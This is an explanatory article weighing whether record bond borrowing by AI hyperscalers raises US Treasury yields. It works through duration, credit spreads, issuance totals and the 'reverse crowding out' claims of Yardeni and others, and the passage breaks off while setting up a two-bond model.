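# Does AI companies' borrowing push up US Treasury yields? The "reverse crowding out" argument

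## The claim and the bond-market terms it rests on

Reverse crowding out is the argument that borrowing by private companies raises the interest rates a government has to pay on its debt. It became a talking point in the US bond market in the summer of 2026. In mid-August the yield on the government's thirty-year bonds reached 5.26%, which Axios' *What rising Treasury yields are telling us* (2026) reported as the highest since June 2007. Meanwhile, the big technology companies were selling huge amounts of bonds to pay for AI data centres. On 29 August, *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026), published in the magazine Fortune, described how Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street strategist, connects the two. He argues that money investors put into AI companies' bonds is money they do not put into government bonds, so the government has to offer a higher return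 to find buyers.

The companies are mainly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five "hyperscalers", which run data centres on a very large scale. They used to pay for investment out of operating cash flow, but now cover a growing share of it with bonds because their capital spending has surged, according to *Economics and markets*, a commentary for the fund manager Vanguard (Baynes, 2026). They can borrow easily, and they expect AI to earn them far more than the interest.

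The US Treasury, the other borrower in this argument, raises money by auctioning debt on a regular schedule. It sells bills that last up to a year, notes that last two to ten years, and bonds that last twenty or thirty. Investors call all of them Treasuries. Fortune (2026) reported early-August rates of about 3.8% for a three-month bill, 4.6% for a ten-year note and more than 5% for a thirty-year bond. The argument is mostly about the longer maturities, where hyperscalers also do much of their borrowing.

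### One ten-year note, taken apart

Suppose a ten-year Treasury note pays $47.50 a year and returns $1,000 at the end. (Real notes pay half the interest every six months, but one payment a year keeps the sums simple.) An investor who buys it for $1,000 and holds it to maturity earns 4.75% a year. That yearly return is the note's yield, and 4.75% is where the ten-year yield closed in August 2026, according to LPL Research's *Weekly Market Commentary September 8, 2026* (2026). The note's payments are fixed, so if investors decide they want 5.75%, its price drops to about $926, at which the same payments return 5.75% a year. A rise in yields is therefore the same event as a fall in bond prices. It increases the government's interest payments only on notes it has yet to sell.

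Traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so the move from 4.75% to 5.75% is 100 basis points. A rise of one basis point lowers the price of this note by about 78 cents. Duration is the approximate percentage fall in a bond's price when its yield rises by one percentage point. For the ten-year note it is about 7.8. The actual loss over a full point is nearer 7.4%, because the price falls more slowly as the yield climbs. A thirty-year bond with the same interest payments has a duration of almost 16 and would lose about 14% from the same rise.

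Investors have to bear that risk, so the amount a company borrows matters less than the amount and maturity together. A billion dollars of thirty-year bonds exposes investors to about as much interest-rate risk as two billion dollars of ten-year notes, so analysts would call it two billion dollars of "ten-year equivalents".

Now suppose that a hyperscaler sells a ten-year bond too. Its credit is good but a company can go bust, and its bonds are harder to resell than Treasuries, so investors want a bit more: 5.55%, say. The difference of 80 basis points is the credit spread. Spreads are small for investment-grade companies, those that the rating agencies place at BBB- (Baa3 on Moody's scale) or above, which most insurers, pension funds and index funds may hold. The relation is simple addition:

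corporate yield = Treasury yield + credit spread

5.55% = 4.75% + 0.80%

Most of Yardeni's argument concerns which of the two numbers on the right moves when companies flood the market with bonds.

Economists also split the Treasury yield itself into two parts. For a ten-year note, the first part is the average return investors expect from buying a three-month bill instead and replacing it every three months for ten years. The second is the term premium, the extra yield that compensates investors for the risk that rates rise and the note loses value. Nobody can observe either part directly. LPL Research cites a New York Fed model that put the ten-year term premium at about 0.75% at the end of August, which leaves roughly 4% for expected short-term rates. Another Federal Reserve model put the premium at 0.87% on 21 August. Those two estimates are close, but LPL warns that estimates from different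 models can differ by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, about as much as the entire premium.

A yield can also be split into expected inflation and the real yield, which is the remainder. The Treasury sells some notes whose payments rise with consumer prices. The gap between the yield on an ordinary note and the yield on one of these, called the breakeven rate, roughly measures the inflation investors expect. LPL Research puts the five-year breakeven at around 2.32% at the end of August. If investors expected the same inflation over ten years, the note in the example would have a real yield of about 2.4%. In March the five-year breakeven had been above 2.5%, so expected inflation fell slightly while the ten-year yield rose. LPL concludes that almost all of the rise was in real yields. This is consistent with reverse crowding out, but equally with larger deficits or a central bank that investors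 expect to be tougher. It is evidence against the idea that yields rose simply because bondholders feared inflation.

The term premium should rise if AI bonds raise yields by leaving investors with more long-term debt than they wanted. If the AI boom raises yields because the economy as a whole wants to invest more than it saves, expected real short-term rates should rise too. That could happen even if no hyperscaler sold a bond.

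### Yardeni's four steps

The note that Ma reported came out on Monday 24 August. Its reasoning on AI debt comes down to this:

1. Companies are selling investment-grade bonds at a record pace, about $1.7 trillion from January to July 2026, some 27% more than a year earlier.
2. So much supply would normally force companies to offer a wider credit spread, but demand for AI-related bonds has been so strong that spreads have barely widened.
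3. The market has therefore adjusted through higher Treasury yields.
4. AI borrowing is therefore crowding out the government.

Sources differ on the issuance total. *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition*, an Axios article on the same note, used a figure of $1.36 trillion from the trade association SIFMA, with the same 27% growth. The claim about spreads also needs some care because S&P Global had warned in July, as Ma mentions, that hyperscalers were paying a higher premium than before. Even if both observations are right, the argument also depends on how Yardeni connects them to Treasuries.

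If investors already own plenty of the hyperscaler bonds yielding 5.55% and will buy more only at 5.75%, the yield can rise in two ways. The spread can widen from 80 to 100 basis points while the Treasury yield stays at 4.75%, in which case the company's shareholders bear the extra cost and the government pays nothing more. Or the spread can stay at 80 basis points while the Treasury yield rises to 4.95%, in which case every new ten-year note costs the government an extra 20 basis points. The second outcome is likely if investors see the two bonds as near substitutes. They sell Treasuries to buy the higher-yielding corporate bond, which pushes Treasury prices down and yields up until the usual gap returns. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) likewise says the effect is strongest where AI debt competes directly with Treasuries for the same investors' money.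 This doesn't seem far-fetched for the safest issuers, since Microsoft, as Axios notes, has a higher credit rating than the US government.

A steady spread also has another explanation. If the hyperscalers sold no extra bonds but investors became worried about the federal deficit, the Treasury yield could rise to 4.95%. Investors would still want 80 basis points more from a company than from the government, so the corporate yield would rise to 5.75%. These are the same numbers as before, but AI had nothing to do with them. Narrow spreads are compatible with Yardeni's conclusion, but they can't establish it alone. That would take evidence about who bought which bonds, or about which yield moved first.

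Yardeni offers some evidence about buyers. In the twelve months before his note, private foreign investors bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds, according to Yardeni Research figures that Axios quotes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same investors were still adding to their Treasuries and the figures leave out foreign central banks and domestic buyers. Nobody knows how much of the $390 billion would have gone into Treasuries if the corporate bonds had not been on offer.

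The line that Fortune quoted most prominently, "Capital flowing into corporate bonds is capital not flowing into Treasuries," is true for a fund manager with a fixed sum to invest, but it doesn't follow for the whole economy. Meta spends the money it borrows on chips and construction, and its suppliers and their workers put some of what they earn back into bonds, including Treasuries. A more defensible version of the argument is that the borrowing leaves investors as a group holding more long-term debt, and they may want a higher yield on all of it.

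### Crowding out, and the reverse

Economists normally use "crowding out" for the opposite case, in which public borrowing displaces private investment. A government borrows to cover a deficit, its demand for funds pushes up interest rates, and a company that would have borrowed at 5% to build a factory drops the plan at 6%. Commentators still ask whether this is happening during the AI boom. RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, looked for signs that public borrowing was crowding companies out of the bond market and answered "not yet", though it saw a risk that rates would rise as the hyperscalers kept spending.

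In the version Fortune reported, private borrowing raises the interest rates the government pays. Yardeni wrote that the AI revolution was producing "a classic crowding-out effect" and did not call it reverse. The phrase "reverse crowding out" appears in a post on X, quoted in Ma's article, by Jurrien Timmer, director of global macro at the fund company Fidelity. Fortune based its headline on the phrase. LPL Research combines the two descriptions, calling the effect "textbook crowding out, running in an unfamiliar direction".

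"Reverse" is the better word, but the analogy with ordinary crowding out is still imperfect. In the ordinary case, higher yields prevent some private investment, such as a new factory. The Treasury doesn't borrow less when yields rise, because it has to sell whatever debt the deficit requires at whatever yield clears the auction. AI borrowing can therefore make federal debt more expensive without reducing it, and may even increase it, since the extra interest adds to the deficit. If higher yields do crowd anyone out, it will be borrowers who can decide not to borrow, such as a family looking at mortgage rates.

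People who use the term don't all mean the same mechanism. Axios quotes two fixed-income managers who both see crowding. Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments describes corporate bonds competing with long-dated Treasuries for investors' demand. Tony Rodriguez of Nuveen says greater demand for capital is pushing up rates for everybody worldwide. Alekseeva's mechanism requires AI companies to sell bonds, especially long-dated ones, while Rodriguez's requires only that they invest, however they fund it.

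### Where the idea came from

The argument was about ten months old when Fortune put it in a headline. In late 2025, the week after Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan asked what would happen if AI spending began to compete with the government for borrowed funds. He cited Jason Thomas of the investment firm Carlyle, who calculated that US companies had borrowed the equivalent of 15% of GDP from investors in earlier decades, but lent the equivalent of 22% of GDP between 2009 and the pandemic, counting their cash hoards, share buybacks and special dividends. This freed up private money to fund the government's growing debt. Dolan wrote that the Treasury might find itself in "a beauty contest with the world's biggest companies" if AI investment used up that cash.

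This argument differs somewhat from Yardeni's and is in one way stronger, because a cash-rich company that becomes a borrower affects the Treasury in two ways. It stops supplying funds that might have gone into government debt, and it starts borrowing from other investors. But Dolan thought that one week's bond sales would not change much and that the Federal Reserve and economic growth remained central.

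In January 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, asked who would buy the year's new investment-grade bonds. Apollo's *Growing IG Issuance Will Put Upward Pressure on Rates and Credit Spreads* collects ten banks' forecasts of that issuance, which range from about $1.6 trillion to $2.25 trillion. Slok's question was about the marginal buyer, the investor whose money the market needs to place the last of the bonds. If that investor would otherwise have bought Treasuries, the general level of interest rates should rise. If the money came out of mortgage bonds, mortgage spreads should widen instead. Slok expected upward pressure on both rates and credit spreads during 2026. In Yardeni's later account, rates rise but credit spreads, the extra yield companies pay over Treasuries, hardly move.

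In March, Ma's *U.S. debt is competing with a record supply of corporate bonds* (2026) reported the busiest day ever for US corporate bond sales, when companies led by Amazon sold more than $65 billion of investment-grade debt. Analysts at Deutsche Bank thought the sales had put some upward pressure on the ten-year Treasury yield. People cite Slok as having predicted this pressure, but a few weeks earlier he had written that government auctions still showed very solid demand for long Treasuries. By 17 August, National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) reported that many investors and analysts saw AI borrowing playing a growing role in raising yields, because it was straining the market's ability to absorb so much debt.

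Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also discussed the borrowing on television on 20 August, the day after the Treasury announced larger buybacks of its own long bonds (CNBC, 2026). He said much of the corporate issuance was "almost yield-agnostic", because the companies expected such high returns from AI that they didn't really care what they paid to borrow. He conceded that the AI build-out was causing a "short-term competition for capital". He also found it odd that the companies were borrowing for so long. As a finance chief, he would have looked at five-year debt, because he thinks AI will raise productivity, which will slow inflation and bring rates down.

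If Bessent is right about the companies' attitude, the argument gets stronger. Most borrowers cut back when yields rise, which limits the increase. But the hyperscalers and the Treasury, which has a deficit to fund, would both keep borrowing regardless of the yield, so yields would have to rise until other borrowers dropped out or new savers started lending. Bessent's remark is an impression rather than a measurement, though, and he has an interest in pointing to an AI boom because it leaves him with less to explain about a deficit of around $2 trillion.

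On 31 August he told CNBC (2026) that people kept hearing about a "crowding problem" from AI financing, but that the build-out would bring a productivity boom, perhaps within three to six months. The following evening, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers, he listed "large borrowings by AI institutions" as part of the puzzle of high yields, according to Axios' *How the Trump administration sees its bond market test* (2026).

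### Three claims under one name

Much of the disagreement over reverse crowding out is about the size of the effect, and people conflate three claims that need very different amounts of evidence.

The modest claim is that AI borrowing raises Treasury yields at least slightly. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand*, for example, says that record sales of long corporate bonds "may be modestly affecting" demand for long Treasuries. The modest claim is very likely true, because it requires only that some investors treat a Microsoft bond as a partial substitute for a Treasury, and even a couple of basis points would count.

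A bolder claim is that AI borrowing raises Treasury yields enough that a finance minister or a home buyer should care. There is no official threshold, but tens of basis points seems a fair reading. The four steps are little help here because they give the direction of the effect but not its size, so someone could accept all four and still believe the effect is tiny.

The boldest claim is that AI borrowing is the main cause of the 2026 rise in yields. On 10 March, the day of the Amazon sale, the ten-year yield reached a high of 4.16%; it ended August at 4.75%. AI borrowing would have to explain more than 30 of those roughly 60 basis points to account for most of the rise. If it contributed only five, the modest claim would be true but this one would be false. David Zervos, chief market strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, comes closest to making this claim. Axios reports that he dismissed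 fiscal worries as the main driver and pointed to fierce competition for capital. But he was referring to all the attractive alternatives to government bonds, and hyperscaler debt is only one of them. The asset manager PIMCO, by contrast, holds that AI's financing needs do not override the cyclical drivers of yields.

Yardeni also stops short of the boldest claim. In the preview of his note on MacroMicro, corporate issuance is one of seven reasons for higher yields, along with the government's borrowing needs, inflation shocks, uncertainty about the Federal Reserve, strong growth, a higher neutral interest rate (the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy) and a weak yen. He expected the ten-year yield to stay mostly between 4% and 5%, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that he saw yields as merely returning to their normal level before the 2008 financial crisis.

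## How much the hyperscalers borrow, and how it compares with the Treasury

The hyperscalers sold about $132 billion of bonds from January to July 2026, or 11% of US investment-grade supply, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. They had sold $17 billion in all of 2023, $20 billion in 2024 and $93 billion in 2025. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) puts the five companies' dollar borrowing at around $160 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. That figure comes from AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Alphabet's August sale accounts for most of the difference between the two totals.

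Four companies did the borrowing. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists dollar bonds of $63 billion from Amazon, $45 billion from Alphabet, and $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle. Microsoft issued nothing, which matters a little for the argument because its highly rated bonds would be the group's most similar to Treasuries. Brill, who runs investment-grade portfolios at the fund manager Invesco, wrote in late November, but his dollar figures add up to AMRO's September total. Either the companies sold very few dollar bonds in the autumn or his figures predate those sales.

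The borrowing comes in a few very large bond sales. Meta's sale in October 2025 was the largest high-grade bond sale on record that didn't finance a takeover, according to Quartz (2026). In March 2026 Amazon raised about $54 billion in several currencies, which IFR, a capital-markets magazine, called the largest corporate bond sale ever. Nvidia and Amazon each sold $25 billion of bonds in the early summer, according to *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026). *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) reported that Alphabet was preparing a sale of the same size in August.

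| Date | Borrower | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | $18 billion | Quartz |
| October 2025 | Meta | $30 billion | Quartz |
| Early 2026 | Oracle | $25 billion | IFR |
| March 2026 | Amazon | about $54 billion, several currencies | Quartz |
| June 2026 | Nvidia | $25 billion | Ma |
| July 2026 | Amazon | $25 billion | Ma |
| August 2026 | Alphabet | $25 billion | Prior |

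Nvidia isn't a hyperscaler, but its bond sale followed the usual pattern, with maturities that Coinlive reports ranged from two to thirty years. Alphabet has also sold a 100-year bond in sterling.

Comparisons with the previous year can mislead because the hyperscalers' rush to borrow only started in September 2025. The bank BNP Paribas counted $220 billion of hyperscaler debt in 2026 up to 10 August, about $207 billion more than in the same part of 2025, according to CTV News (2026). That is roughly 17 times the 2025 figure of about $13 billion. Growth rates will look much lower once the comparison includes the months from September 2025.

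### $1.7 trillion or $1.36 trillion

The two totals for investment-grade sales through July, $1.7 trillion in Ma and $1.36 trillion in Axios, seem to cover different markets. SIFMA's *Quarterly Report* (2026) shows $1.52 trillion of corporate bond sales in the first half of the year, including junk bonds, which agencies rate below investment grade, and convertibles, which holders can exchange for shares. The same series reached $1.90 trillion by the end of August, according to SIFMA's *US Corporate Bonds Statistics* (2026). Ma's total of about $1.7 trillion for the end of July falls between these figures, so it seems to include all corporate bonds, not only investment-grade ones.

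The $1.36 trillion figure very probably covers only investment-grade bonds, and the $1.7 trillion figure all corporate bonds. Investment-grade bonds made up only 75% of corporate bond sales in the second quarter. BNY's *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality* (2026) counted $1.22 trillion of them in the first half, and one more month of sales brings that close to $1.36 trillion. Somebody seems to have mixed the two series. Ma reports that Yardeni expects sales to pass $2 trillion for the first time, which could only be true of investment-grade sales, because sales of all corporate bonds had already reached $2.2 trillion in 2025.

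The growth rate survives the confusion. SIFMA's quarterly numbers imply that all corporate sales grew by 28% in the first half, close to the 27% that both articles give. (The report itself prints 12.5% for the year to date, which is the growth rate for 2025 and looks like a leftover.)

A more serious problem for Yardeni's first step is that most of this borrowing has nothing to do with AI. A 27% rise to $1.36 trillion means investment-grade sales grew by about $290 billion. The hyperscalers' dollar sales grew by about $120 billion over the same months, taking BNP Paribas' low figure for early 2025 as the base, so they account for about two-fifths of the increase. Banks and other financial firms sold 46% of all corporate bonds in the second quarter, against 14% for technology companies. Using the record total as evidence that AI is crowding out the Treasury therefore counts a lot of ordinary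 bank funding as AI borrowing.

### Borrowing that the dollar totals miss

The hyperscalers have also borrowed heavily abroad. Brill adds about $36 billion in foreign currencies for Amazon and $35 billion for Alphabet, bringing the group's 2026 total to around $229 billion. By late June, foreign currencies made up more than a third of the roughly $170 billion issued, according to Aviva Investors (2026). Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026) reports that Amazon and Alphabet issued about €17.5 billion and 6.3 billion Swiss francs in the first half of the year. Amazon also raised C$14 billion, a record for a Canadian dollar bond sale, according to The Next Web's *Amazon raises C$14 billion in the largest Canadian dollar bond sale* (2026). Alphabet is now the fourth-largest borrower in a widely used index of sterling corporate bonds, according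 to Bahceli's *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets*.

There is good reason to leave foreign-currency debt out of direct comparisons with Treasury borrowing, though many published totals include it. A pension fund in London that buys Alphabet's sterling bond is more likely to give up a British government bond than a US Treasury. Large investors compare yields across countries, so sterling debt will still put some upward pressure on Treasury yields, but it should have less effect than the same amount of dollar debt.

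Hyperscalers and data-centre developers together sold almost $368 billion of bonds worldwide by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). The article adds that this group's borrowing grew by twice as much as governments' did. That comparison is weak support for Yardeni, because the article's worldwide count must leave out most government auctions, including the Treasury's. Its total for all borrowers is $6.61 trillion, while SIFMA's *US Fixed Income Securities Statistics* (2026) puts sales of US bonds alone at $10.3 trillion through October.

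EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's measure of debt related to advanced computing had passed $680 billion for the year by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The Fed's measure includes junk bonds and bonds that companies sell privately to large institutions. A separate market estimate was $599 billion. The five hyperscalers' own bonds are thus perhaps a third of the wider AI borrowing, and almost any figure between $130 billion and $680 billion can be cited accurately.

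Hyperscalers do some of this borrowing through little-known separate companies, which take out the loan, build the data centre and lease it to the hyperscaler. The loan appears on the separate company's balance sheet, although the lenders are relying on the hyperscaler's rent. Fortune (2026) cites a tally by the newspaper Nikkei that put such hidden obligations at $1.65 trillion, more than the $1.35 trillion on the hyperscalers' own books. The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion.

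These trillions don't belong in the bond totals because they are largely promises to pay for things later. According to EconoTimes, more than $1 trillion is in leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion is in guarantees and contract commitments. Investors don't have to find money now for a lease that begins in 2029. The promises affect the bond market when somebody borrows against them, and the wider counts already include that debt if it takes the form of bonds. Private loans, including floating-rate ones that the borrower swaps into fixed rates, are additional to those counts.

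Hyperscalers have borrowed faster than forecasters expected. In March Bank of America raised its forecast of their 2026 issuance to $175 billion (RTTNews, *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast*, 2026), but by August BNP Paribas had counted well over that amount. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) cites Wall Street estimates of $250 billion in dollar bonds for 2026, including SpaceX's, or about $400 billion with other AI and technology borrowers. For later years, Ma gives an expected total of $300 billion a year for the five hyperscalers.

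Whether they need to borrow that much depends on their cash flow. Analysts expect the five companies' capital spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.08 trillion in 2027 and then roughly level off, according to *Chief Investment Officer*. Brill expects their free cash flow (the cash from operations minus capital spending) to bottom out at about -$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, so that borrowing needs might start to fall in 2028. The companies can also sell shares, as Alphabet and Meta decided to do in 2026.

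### Why they borrow for so long

AMRO puts the average maturity of the hyperscalers' dollar bonds, weighted by size, at 16.5 years. The average for all new US corporate bonds was 9.8 years in the second quarter, according to SIFMA.

The usual explanation for long-term borrowing is that companies match the length of their debts to the life of what they are buying. Land, buildings and power connections can last twenty or thirty years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*. A company that paid for them with five-year bonds would have to refinance several times, at whatever rates were then available. In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas add a reason to fix the rate as well. They argue that a data centre's earnings don't rise and fall with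 interest rates over the business cycle, so a floating rate would make profits more volatile for no benefit.

This explains only part of the borrowing. Technology companies write off their AI chips over five or six years, so a thirty-year bond lasts through several generations of the chips it pays for. Demand from buyers probably helps too. Insurers want long bonds to match payments they will owe decades from now, and long corporate bonds were relatively scarce at the start of 2026, according to Brill.

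Hyperscalers account for an especially large share of the longest-dated bonds. PIMCO calculated in May 2026 that they had sold about $21 billion of ten-year dollar bonds since January, or 13% of investment-grade supply at that maturity. At thirty years they had sold about $32 billion, more than 30% of supply. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* found that they made up about 4% of the investment-grade market but a third of issuance at thirty years and longer.

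Other companies were shifting away from long bonds. Excluding the hyperscalers, thirty-year bonds made up less than 10% of investment-grade supply, the lowest share in several years, according to PIMCO. SIFMA's average maturity for new corporate bonds was no higher in mid-2026 than in late 2024, when it was 11.1 years. The hyperscalers' long bonds therefore partly replaced those that other companies were no longer issuing. Investors who wanted long corporate bonds would otherwise have had trouble finding them, and they could buy some of the hyperscalers' bonds without selling Treasuries.

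### Converting to ten-year equivalents

The conversion to ten-year equivalents takes one line:

ten-year equivalents = amount × duration ÷ duration of the ten-year note

Suppose a hyperscaler raises $10 billion in three parts and, for simplicity, pays 5.55% on each. The ten-year Treasury note from the earlier example has a duration of about 7.8.

| Maturity | Amount | Duration | Ten-year equivalents |
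|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $3 billion | 4.3 | $1.7 billion |
| 10 years | $3 billion | 7.5 | $2.9 billion |
| 30 years | $4 billion | 14.5 | $7.4 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | | $12.0 billion |

The $10 billion sale gives investors as much interest-rate risk as $12 billion of ten-year Treasury notes. The thirty-year bonds raised only 40% of the money but account for more than 60% of that risk. If the company had sold only five-year bonds, the risk would have matched that of about $5.5 billion of ten-year notes. The choice of maturity can therefore more than double the interest-rate risk from a given amount of borrowing.

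In February 2026, De Vere and colleagues applied this conversion to the whole year. Wall Street estimates of AI-related investment-grade issuance centred on $300 billion, which they converted to as much as $360 billion of ten-year equivalents, at the same 1.2 multiplier as in the example. They estimated that this was about an eighth of the interest-rate risk the Treasury supplies through its own sales.

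That fraction implies a Treasury supply of around $2.9 trillion in ten-year equivalents. The Treasury sold much more than that in dollar terms, $4.8 trillion in 2025 excluding bills, according to SIFMA. But most of it was in notes of ten years or less, and a two-year note carries little interest-rate risk. Converting to ten-year equivalents makes AI debt larger and Treasury debt smaller, which raises AI debt from 6% of Treasury supply to 12%.

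### An eighth, 15%, a fifth or 68%

Published comparisons put AI borrowing at between an eighth and more than two-thirds of the Treasury's. They differ mainly because they use different measures of both AI borrowing and Treasury borrowing.

| Source | AI borrowing | Treasury borrowing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vere and colleagues | $300 billion forecast for 2026, as up to $360 billion of ten-year equivalents | Everything it sells, in ten-year equivalents | About an eighth |
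| Ramaswamy, quoted by BNN Bloomberg | AI-related issuance, by duration | Everything it sells, by duration | Roughly 15% |
| AMRO, in Newsroom America | $160 billion from five companies, in dollars | $800 billion of 10-, 20- and 30-year securities | About a fifth |
| JPMorgan, according to ZeroLive | About $320 billion from six companies | "Long-duration" borrowing, apparently about $470 billion | 68% |

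The first two figures share a source. Srini Ramaswamy, one of the three Dallas economists, gave Reuters the higher figure a few months after the February article, by which time the companies had borrowed more than most people expected.

AMRO's fraction is higher because it leaves out Treasury notes of two to seven years, which together supply a good deal of risk. It also compares dollar amounts without adjusting for maturity, but this distorts the comparison little because the average maturities are similar. The hyperscalers' average is 16.5 years, and the average for the $800 billion in Treasuries is somewhere between fifteen and nineteen years, judging by the split between ten-year notes and longer bonds.

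The JPMorgan figure needs more caution. *Hyperscaler debt issuance in 2026 is almost 70% of Treasury Bond Issuance*, a late-October blog post by Mark (2026), took the figure from a thread on Reddit's wallstreetbets forum. ZeroLive's *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*, an automated summary of a Yahoo Finance article, attributes the finding to JPMorgan and says that six companies, "including Oracle and Microsoft", had issued about $320 billion. Neither page identifies the JPMorgan research, and at least one detail is doubtful because, by Brill's account, Microsoft issued no debt in 2026.

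The 68% figure probably compares AI debt of every maturity, including five-year bonds, with only the Treasury's twenty- and thirty-year debt, the two maturities it calls "bonds". If $320 billion is 68% of the Treasury total, that total is about $470 billion. According to SIFMA, the Treasury sold $125 billion of twenty- and thirty-year bonds in the second quarter, a tenth of its sales of debt with maturities over one year. At that rate, it would sell about $500 billion in a full year. Readers who took "Treasury bond issuance" to mean all federal borrowing would have greatly overestimated the size of AI debt relative to government borrowing.

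The ratio of hyperscaler to Treasury borrowing can change tenfold depending on which Treasury maturities are counted. By AMRO's figure, the hyperscalers borrowed $160 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The Treasury sold about $3.7 trillion of debt maturing in more than one year over the same period, based on a total that includes the third-quarter figure from SIFMA's *Key Takeaways for 3Q26* (2026). The hyperscalers' borrowing was about 4% of that amount, but 20% of Treasury sales with maturities of ten years or more and over 40% of sales of twenty- and thirty-year bonds alone.

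For the longest maturities, it is fairer to compare the hyperscalers' long bonds with the Treasury's. PIMCO's figure for the hyperscalers' thirty-year bonds was $32 billion in not quite five months. At $125 billion a quarter, the Treasury would have sold about $200 billion of twenty- and thirty-year bonds in the same period, so the hyperscalers sold about 15% or 16% as much. This calculation is rough, but the result is close to the Dallas estimates, which used a different method, so an eighth to a sixth of the Treasury's borrowing seems a reasonable working figure for AI borrowing. That is large for a handful of companies that barely used the bond market two years earlier, but the federal government still supplies six to eight times as much long-term risk as they do.

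### New debt and replaced debt

All the totals so far are gross, meaning they count every bond sold, including those sold to pay off old ones. An investor whose Verizon bond matures can put the money into a new one without selling other holdings, so net issuance is a better guide to how much extra debt the market must hold.

Companies sold about $2.55 trillion of corporate bonds in the twelve months to June 2026, according to SIFMA's quarterly figures, but the amount outstanding grew by only roughly half a trillion dollars, or 4.2%, to $12.1 trillion. So about four-fifths of the new bonds replaced old ones.

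The hyperscalers have few old bonds to repay, so their share of net borrowing is much higher than their 11% share of gross borrowing. This is the best quantitative reason to take their borrowing seriously. Advisor Perspectives (2026) put their net supply to the main dollar index at $120 billion by early August, about 90% of what they had sold by Vanguard's count. In late 2025 JPMorgan expected net investment-grade supply to rise 54% in 2026, to $802 billion, according to Oninvest's *AI boom will lead to record bond offering in 2026* (2025). If seven-twelfths of that had arrived by the end of July, the hyperscalers' $120 billion would be about a quarter of it.

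The Treasury refinances on an even larger scale. It sold $16 trillion of debt in the first half of 2026, mostly bills that it replaces every few weeks or months. Its net borrowing is close to the deficit, around $2 trillion a year. The hyperscalers' net borrowing of $120 billion is about a tenth of the federal deficit over the same seven months.

On 24 September, FT Alphaville, the Financial Times' markets blog, compared the growth of Treasuries and corporate bonds. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) reproduces its charts, which show the stock of Treasuries still growing faster than the corporate bond market, despite all the new corporate bonds. SIFMA's figures are consistent with this. The whole US bond market, excluding mortgage- and asset-backed securities, grew by 7.0% in the year to June, much faster than the corporate part. The government has been adding more debt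 than companies have, so if more debt raises yields, its borrowing has probably raised them more.

Another FT Alphaville chart gives Yardeni's argument more support. It shows that hyperscalers account for about half of the change in the interest-rate risk borrowers had supplied so far in 2026, compared with the same point in 2025. Their share of the total is still small because the Treasury's auctions are huge, but those auctions have hardly grown. The Treasury sold 1.1% more debt with maturities over one year in the second quarter than a year before, while corporate sales rose 41%.

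Which chart matters more depends on what investors already expected. Bond prices should reflect expected borrowing, and the Treasury announces its auctions well in advance. A jump in hyperscaler borrowing that exceeded forecasts would then move yields more than its size suggests, because prices would not yet reflect it. But future deficits can also surprise investors without any change in this quarter's auctions, and issuance data can't show when that happens.

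## How corporate bonds compete with Treasuries for investors

Suppose Amazon sells $5 billion of thirty-year bonds. Insurers, pension funds and bond funds buy most of them. These investors rarely keep billions in idle cash, so some sell bonds they already own, and others have less to spend at the next thirty-year Treasury auction. The Treasury still sells as many bonds as it had planned, so their yield has to rise until somebody is willing to hold them. TwentyFour Asset Management thinks this happens whenever Amazon or Alphabet sells $5 billion or $6 billion of thirty-year bonds, because pension funds, insurers and asset managers also buy thirty-year Treasuries.

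How many Treasuries an investor gives up to buy corporate bonds depends on the investor. A life insurer owes annuity payments decades from now, so it wants bonds whose value rises and falls with the value of those payments. Long-term Amazon bonds and long-term Treasuries both meet that need. Once the insurer has enough long-term bonds, each new one replaces an old one, which could just as well be a railway's bond as a Treasury.

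A fund that tracks the whole US investment-grade bond market has less choice. It holds every bond in proportion to the amount outstanding, so if Treasuries make up half of its index, each dollar it moves into a new Amazon bond comes from selling about 50 cents of Treasuries and 50 cents of everything else. MSCI cites such investors as an example of those for whom ordinary corporate debt competes directly with Treasuries. But the index also adds new Treasuries, and SIFMA's figures show government debt growing faster than corporate debt, so index funds have probably been shifting towards Treasuries overall, with AI bonds only slowing the shift.

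### A model with two bonds

A small model with only two bonds, a corporate bond and a Treasury, helps to show what the direct route implies for yields and spreads. When the yield on either bond rises by a basis point, investors want b billion dollars more of it. They also want c billion dollars less of the other, because some of them switch. The remaining b − c billion dollars comes from outside the bond market, for example from bank deposits or shares. So c is smaller than b, and the closer c is to b, the more readily investors swap one bond for the other.

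Now companies sell an extra S billion dollars of bonds, while the Treasury sells no more and no less than before. Yields have to move until investors want exactly S more corporate bonds and exactly as many Treasuries as they already had:

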